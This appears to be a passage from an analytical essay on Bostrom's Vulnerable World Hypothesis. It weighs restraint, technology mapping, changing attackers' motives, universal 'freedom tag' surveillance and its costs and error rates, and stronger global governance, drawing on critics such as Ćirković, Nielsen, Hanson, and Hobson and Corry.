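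*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Amodei's company could gain if smaller rivals struggled to meet the requirements, which is a reason to examine the plan's details but does not show whether the danger is real.

A more serious difficulty, which Bostrom raised with Anderson, is that restraint by one country may achieve little. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks suggests that the leading companies could wait 60 to 90 days once without losing their lead. They could lose it fairly quickly if they had to wait before every new generation and their foreign rivals did not.

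Bostrom himself has since written about when to build superintelligence, and he is less keen on delay than a reader of the 2019 article might expect. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ageing. In a simple model, people alive today have about 40 years left, but could live for about 1,400 years if superintelligence went well and kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On those numbers, launching it raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 per cent.

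In Bostrom's more detailed models, which allow for safety improving over time, the best course is often to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before full deployment. This is closer to Amodei's short waits than to a long moratorium. Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

The 97 per cent figure depends on counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom chose that perspective deliberately, but anyone who also cares about future generations should accept far less risk, since extinction would prevent them from ever living. A note in his 2019 article had already hinted at the harm of delay. It described the "bleeding world hypothesis", the idea that the world is constantly losing a great deal of value, for example because people are dying of old age. If that is true and dangerous technology could also stop the losses,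 the argument for slowing it is weaker.

### Looking into the urn

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too easily on restricting technology. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show what a player must invent before something else becomes available. Researchers could use the map to identify black-ball technologies and avoid developing them.

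Ćirković compares Bostrom to a driver whose car has broken down. A car has tens of thousands of parts, so repairing it "in general" looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know how they fit together, but a mechanic with a good mental map can find the fault. He argues that technology is especially easy to map because engineers develop it in steps, each of which they can explain by reference to existing or neighbouring technologies.

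The comparison is a little unfair to Bostrom. He rejects only a general halt and already recommends avoiding particular dangerous lines of research. Ćirković presents the proposal as an addition to Bostrom's policies and grants that it could count as more careful risk assessment. Still, he identifies a gap in the article, which says little about how people would find out which technologies to slow.

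Ćirković anticipates the objection that if nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably faint. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright, an inventor of the aeroplane, said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. But these examples give as much reason to doubt the map as to trust it, because they show only that surprising things can be done.

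Ćirković notes that H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel and that the book inspired Szilard. A map of future technologies could therefore have included the bomb decades before anyone built one. But it could not have shown how hard the bomb would be to build, and Bostrom's argument depends on that. Mapping is probably most useful for technologies a few steps away, such as better DNA synthesizers, and least useful for discoveries in basic science.

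A good map would also be dangerous, since it would show attackers where to look. According to Nielsen, the weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that a crude nuclear bomb could be very simple, but refused to explain the simplest method. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Nielsen thinks something similar happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several people to found leading AI companies.

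### Why fewer would-be destroyers may not help much

TED illustrated the second response, changing motives, with a picture of drones that recognize potential killers and, in Anderson's description, "shower them with love". Bostrom said that reducing the number of such people could mean imprisoning or killing them, or persuading them to see the world differently. But he thought that even halving their number might reduce the risk by only "five or 10 percent".

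This sounds wrong at first, and he did not explain it on stage. In the article he says that nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that it would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore just as uncertain. He does not give the calculation, but a plausible reconstruction follows.

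Let *N* be the number of people who would attack, and suppose that the number needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from one upward, so that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Devastation happens if the number needed is no greater than *N*, and the probability of that is proportional to log *N*. Halving *N* therefore reduces the risk by a fraction log 2 / log *N*. This is 10 per cent for 1,000 attackers and 5 per cent for a million, which matches Bostrom's range. For the roughly 8,000 attackers that his own guess implies, it is about 8 per cent.

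On the same assumptions, halving the risk would mean reducing the number of attackers from 8,000 to its square root, about 90, by changing the minds of almost 99 per cent of them. By the same arithmetic, enlarging the group, as Ćirković thinks repression does, would raise the risk only slowly.

The result depends on spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. If every number of attackers up to some large maximum were equally likely to be the number needed for devastation, halving the group would halve the risk. Bostrom's assumption seems better when people don't know even the scale of a weapon. But his estimate covers only the chance of crossing the threshold for devastation. If each attacker would destroy one city, halving their number would save thousands of cities, which would be well worth doing even if civilization still collapsed.

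Changing motives does little better against Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which very many people each do slight harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a certain share of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took 2 per cent, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

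His evidence is how little most people give to global charity. He admits that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, so he could be too pessimistic. In any case, governments would not need to make people kinder if they could agree on and enforce a tax larger than the saving.

Persuasion is more promising when only a few people or states have the power to do harm. In a Type-2a vulnerability, these may be two superpowers or a handful of states. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks such a change in attitudes is difficult to achieve, but easier than converting almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

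The same is true of a new biological technology that only specialists in certain laboratories can use for its first few years. If the formula above held for such small numbers, halving a group of ten potential attackers would cut the risk by 30 per cent, and careful vetting might exclude all of them. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to vet their staff, and this became more important after somebody posted anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, so the threat can come from people who already have access. Bostrom thinks the present system is weak because dangerous people can look for a country with laxer rules, and because vetting still concentrates on access to physical samples when information and technology are increasingly the greater worry. AI that helps novices do specialists'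 work would shorten the period in which vetting a few laboratories is enough.

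## Constant surveillance and stronger global governance

Vetting laboratory staff works only while few people can use a dangerous technology. Once anyone can use it, Bostrom sees no general protection except extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom's argument has five premises:

1. Somebody invents a Type-1 technology, such as easy nukes.
2. Some people would use it, and no punishment would deter them.
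3. The police must therefore stop nearly every attempt.
4. To do that, they must monitor everyone all the time.
5. The warning may come too late to start building the system then.

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. In the interview, Anderson compared the idea to the film *Minority Report* and said that mass surveillance was not a very popular term.

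### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates constant surveillance with a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in all directions and send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station". A "freedom officer" there can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the device off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers.

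The audience laughed when Bostrom suggested calling the device a "freedom tag" to make it more appealing. He explains in a note to the article that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways somebody could use such a system. He also sketches milder versions. In one, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them want an investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag.

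Bostrom thinks a state that fully used existing technology could already deal with much of the Type-1 danger, depending on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. AI models in 2026 can describe video and transcribe speech, so the tag is less futuristic than it was in 2019. Recognizing preparations for a weapon that nobody has used before is much harder. If the weapon were made by heating sand in a microwave oven, a camera could record the process, but someone would have to tell the software that it was dangerous.

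### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been almost $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion) and 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates are the better measure for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, so Bostrom was slightly too optimistic. After growth and inflation since then, $140 per person is just under 1 per cent of world GDP at market rates too.

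It matters more whether anyone could run the system for $140 per person a year, or 1.6 cents an hour, including the device, connection, storage, AI and officers. Suppose a model processes an hour of video as a million tokens, the units AI companies bill by, at a price of ten cents, which was near the bottom of the market in 2025. Analysing one person's video around the clock would then cost $876 a year, about six times the whole budget. A small model inside the tag could cut this greatly by sending on only the unusual moments. The $140 target looks plausible for a system of that kind, but nobody has built one that works at the necessary scale and reliability.

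The average also doesn't show how heavily the cost would fall on the poorest countries, where $140 is more than a tenth of a typical yearly income. Leaving those countries out would give attackers a place to operate.

Bostrom thinks the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. To save that money, governments would have to use the tags for ordinary policing, and they could then add more offences with little extra effort. They could also enforce minor laws selectively. Almost everyone breaks some rule, so a government with footage of everyone could find an offence to use against almost anyone it disliked.

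### False alarms and missed plotters

Suppose one person in a million is plotting to destroy a city, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. In a population of a million, it flags about 100 innocent people along with the plotter. Bostrom expects that after an easily made weapon had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that rate, a world of eight billion would have about 800,000 innocent prisoners.

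This assumes that the system screens each person once. If it wrongly flags one person in 10,000 every day, about 36,000 people in every million will have at least one false alarm within a year, and no government could jail them all. The freedom tag makes such mistakes much less harmful, because an officer looks at the feed before anyone makes an arrest. Checking 800,000 alarms a day for five minutes each would take only about 8,300 officers worldwide, working eight-hour shifts.

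Missed plotters are a more serious problem. If there were 8,000 of them, as Bostrom's guess of one in a million implies, a system that caught 99.9 per cent would miss eight. Civilization would survive losing eight cities, but not eight releases of a pathogen that can kill billions. Bostrom and van der Merwe write in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 *Aeon* essay, that if a technology is destructive and easy enough, "even a single person evading the surveillance network would be completely unacceptable". To have an even chance of catching all 8,000, the police could miss no more than about one in 11,500.

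Surveillance is therefore a better defense against easy nukes than against the worst pathogens. A very good system would save civilization from weapons that destroy one city at a time. If a single attack could destroy civilization, the system would have to be almost perfect, and nobody could know beforehand whether it was that reliable.

### Alternatives to watching everyone

Vaccines, masks and air filters might make an engineered disease survivable without surveillance. Bostrom can answer that such a disease would not then be a black ball, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. That is fair, but it means universal surveillance is necessary only against weapons that less intrusive measures can't stop, and he has no estimate of how likely those are.

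Governments could also monitor particular people and materials. Bostrom recommends tracking key equipment, watching scientists in certain laboratories and improving protection for whistleblowers. The rules on DNA synthesis are similar. Such measures fail when the ingredients for an attack are common household items, but work much better when it requires a specialized machine or a rare material, as nuclear weapons do and biological weapons partly do.

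Ćirković disputes the assumption that a fixed number of people want to destroy the world. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, surveillance that slid towards tyranny would create more of the people it was supposed to catch, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

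A novel is weak evidence for this, and real cases are mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, was tortured in Egyptian prisons in the 1980s, but Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan. Halving the number of attackers would do little to reduce the risk, and by the same calculation, doubling it from 8,000 would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. Ćirković's objection is strongest while a system is being built, when it can already make people's lives miserable but still misses many plotters.

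### Building the system in advance

Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and a popular blogger soon explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, but a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore suggests states could develop the system beforehand without using it to anything like its full extent.

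He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which would be a risk even if nobody intended to use it that way. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but a later government could use the same cameras unlawfully.

The risk is especially serious because a permanent world tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own definition, while people might recover from a disaster at his threshold for devastation. Suppose a standby system adds a 2 per cent risk of lasting tyranny but would prevent devastation in half the cases where a black ball appears. If the two disasters are equally bad, building the system makes sense only if the chance of a black ball is above 4 per cent. If the tyranny is five times as bad, the chance must be above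 20 per cent. Bostrom gives no figures for these quantities, so he has not shown that anyone should start building such a system.

One of his replies is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would receive only the information needed for a legitimate decision. He sees no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Requiring permission conflicts with the need for speed, because if officials have only hours to switch the system on, the parties will be under enormous pressure to agree. Software could avoid the delay by analysing everything continuously and releasing only the alarms, but the system would then no longer be on standby.

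Bostrom also argues that a careful surveillance project started in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse one from being started in a crisis. This is plausible, since frightened governments rarely design good safeguards. But a frightened government could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards, which would be quicker than building a new one. Bostrom notes that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others to build versions without its democratic protections.

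Nielsen doubts that the benefits of Bostrom's scheme would outweigh its drawbacks, but he wants to know whether better surveillance is possible. He calls his goal "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty and privacy while detecting catastrophic threats. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with what they know about people, compared with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He also finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves obvious improvements that few people have tried.

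So far Nielsen has proposed a research programme but no design. His comparison with Apple helps only a little because, as he partly concedes, Apple cannot arrest anyone. Competition may also be hard to arrange, since he describes surveillance as naturally a monopoly. Still, he is asking for the work that Bostrom's argument most needs, and people could do much of it without making anyone wear a tag.

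### Governing states

Surveillance does little against a Type-2a vulnerability, because the state doing the surveillance also controls the weapons. Bostrom thinks it could even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. With Type-2b dangers such as extreme global warming, a state could enforce its own emissions rules perfectly and still fail to persuade other states to adopt any.

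Bostrom therefore wants a global capacity to prevent great-power wars, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate races to develop dangerous technology and manage the worst commons problems. This capacity would not need to make states cooperate on anything else. In the safe-first-strike scenario, a global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and submit to inspections as intrusive as necessary, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case a state cheated.

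If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would have to monitor its citizens or find some other nearly perfect safeguard. Bostrom writes that a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Global governance would in that case include forcing free countries to accept surveillance.

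Bostrom says that with effective global governance, the solution to a safe first strike becomes "trivial", because a global institution would forbid it. This is true only because he assumes the institution is effective. Governments have the authority to stop subsidizing fossil fuels at home, but many still do not because powerful groups benefit. A world authority would also face lobbying, and it would have no outside rival to punish its mistakes.

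Anderson offered a historical argument for expecting such an authority. When roving criminals could take over a society, he said, people created nation-states with police and armies. If a small group could destroy humanity, the same logic would point to centralizing power again. Bostrom agreed that political organization had grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations.

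Recent history is more mixed. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up during the nuclear age. International organizations have also multiplied, but the great powers have kept control of their own weapons. Anderson's history shows that people can build larger political units, but it is much weaker evidence that they will do so in time.

Bostrom shares the worry about how long stronger global governance would take to establish. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain a plan, settle the details and build institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

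A world government is only one of the arrangements Bostrom would accept. In the *Aeon* essay, he and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with a single decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation. They take no position on which is best. In the earlier article, Bostrom wrote that, for his hypothesis, one superpower could in theory be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. He added that the necessary capacity could rely partly on means that are not fully legitimate.

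That remark leaves him open to a criticism from the international relations scholars Hobson and Corry (2023), who warn in *Existential security* that measures to protect humanity may serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". In practice, a security elite in the most powerful countries is likely to decide what threatens humanity and what protecting it requires. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a direct threat from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but there will always be further risks to guard against.

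Bostrom's best defence is that he aims only to prevent disasters few people anywhere want, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. But an institution strong enough to disarm the United States or China could also overrule them on other matters. Bostrom acknowledges the danger when he calls a world government a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no independent country would be left to try something better.

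### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom interrupted his discussion of global governance to stress that it and mass surveillance both had "huge downsides" and "massive risks". He said he was only pointing out that they might be the only ways to survive a black ball. Press coverage did not always emphasize these measures. RealClearBooks' *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), posted a month after the session, mentioned stopping dangerous technology in its headline but not surveillance.

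Some academic readers have treated the remedy as his main message. Hobson and Corry present his hypothesis as the most dramatic sign of where uncritical thinking about security can lead, and describe him as advocating urgent, exceptional measures. Ćirković thinks they misunderstand him, because Bostrom makes the measures proportionate to the threat. Ćirković is right about the article as a whole, but Bostrom encouraged the mistake. In the summary of policy implications on the article's first page, he writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and does not mention the dangers of such a system.

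Bostrom also says in the article that he will say "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, partly because people already know them well, but he does describe some. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people bland and cautious. In a note, he imagines that rulers with an AI police force and robot workers could kill much of their own population without fearing a revolt or an economic collapse. He classes this as a special case of Type-2a, so surveillance technology could itself contribute to a black ball.

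It is therefore unfair to say that Bostrom ignores the downsides, but he can be criticized for mostly just listing the dangers of surveillance and world government, when he sorts dangerous inventions into types and works through examples of each. Hanson objected to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, arguing that researchers who look for new and unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for new and unfamiliar harms. He also cited the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", since it is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that calls for more governance against another that calls for less. Hanson is right that familiarity is a poor excuse for treating the dangers briefly, because although people know a good deal about the Stasi, nobody has lived under a system that could watch everyone at once.

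Bostrom's position had changed little by 2021, when he and van der Merwe conceded that none of this "seems very appealing" and did not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They suggested that leaders start with partial measures, such as giving the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to verify compliance, and requiring licences for do-it-yourself genetic engineering. They added that such measures cover only some of the dangers and may not last, so people with influence over policing or global governance should still consider whether more fundamental changes are needed.
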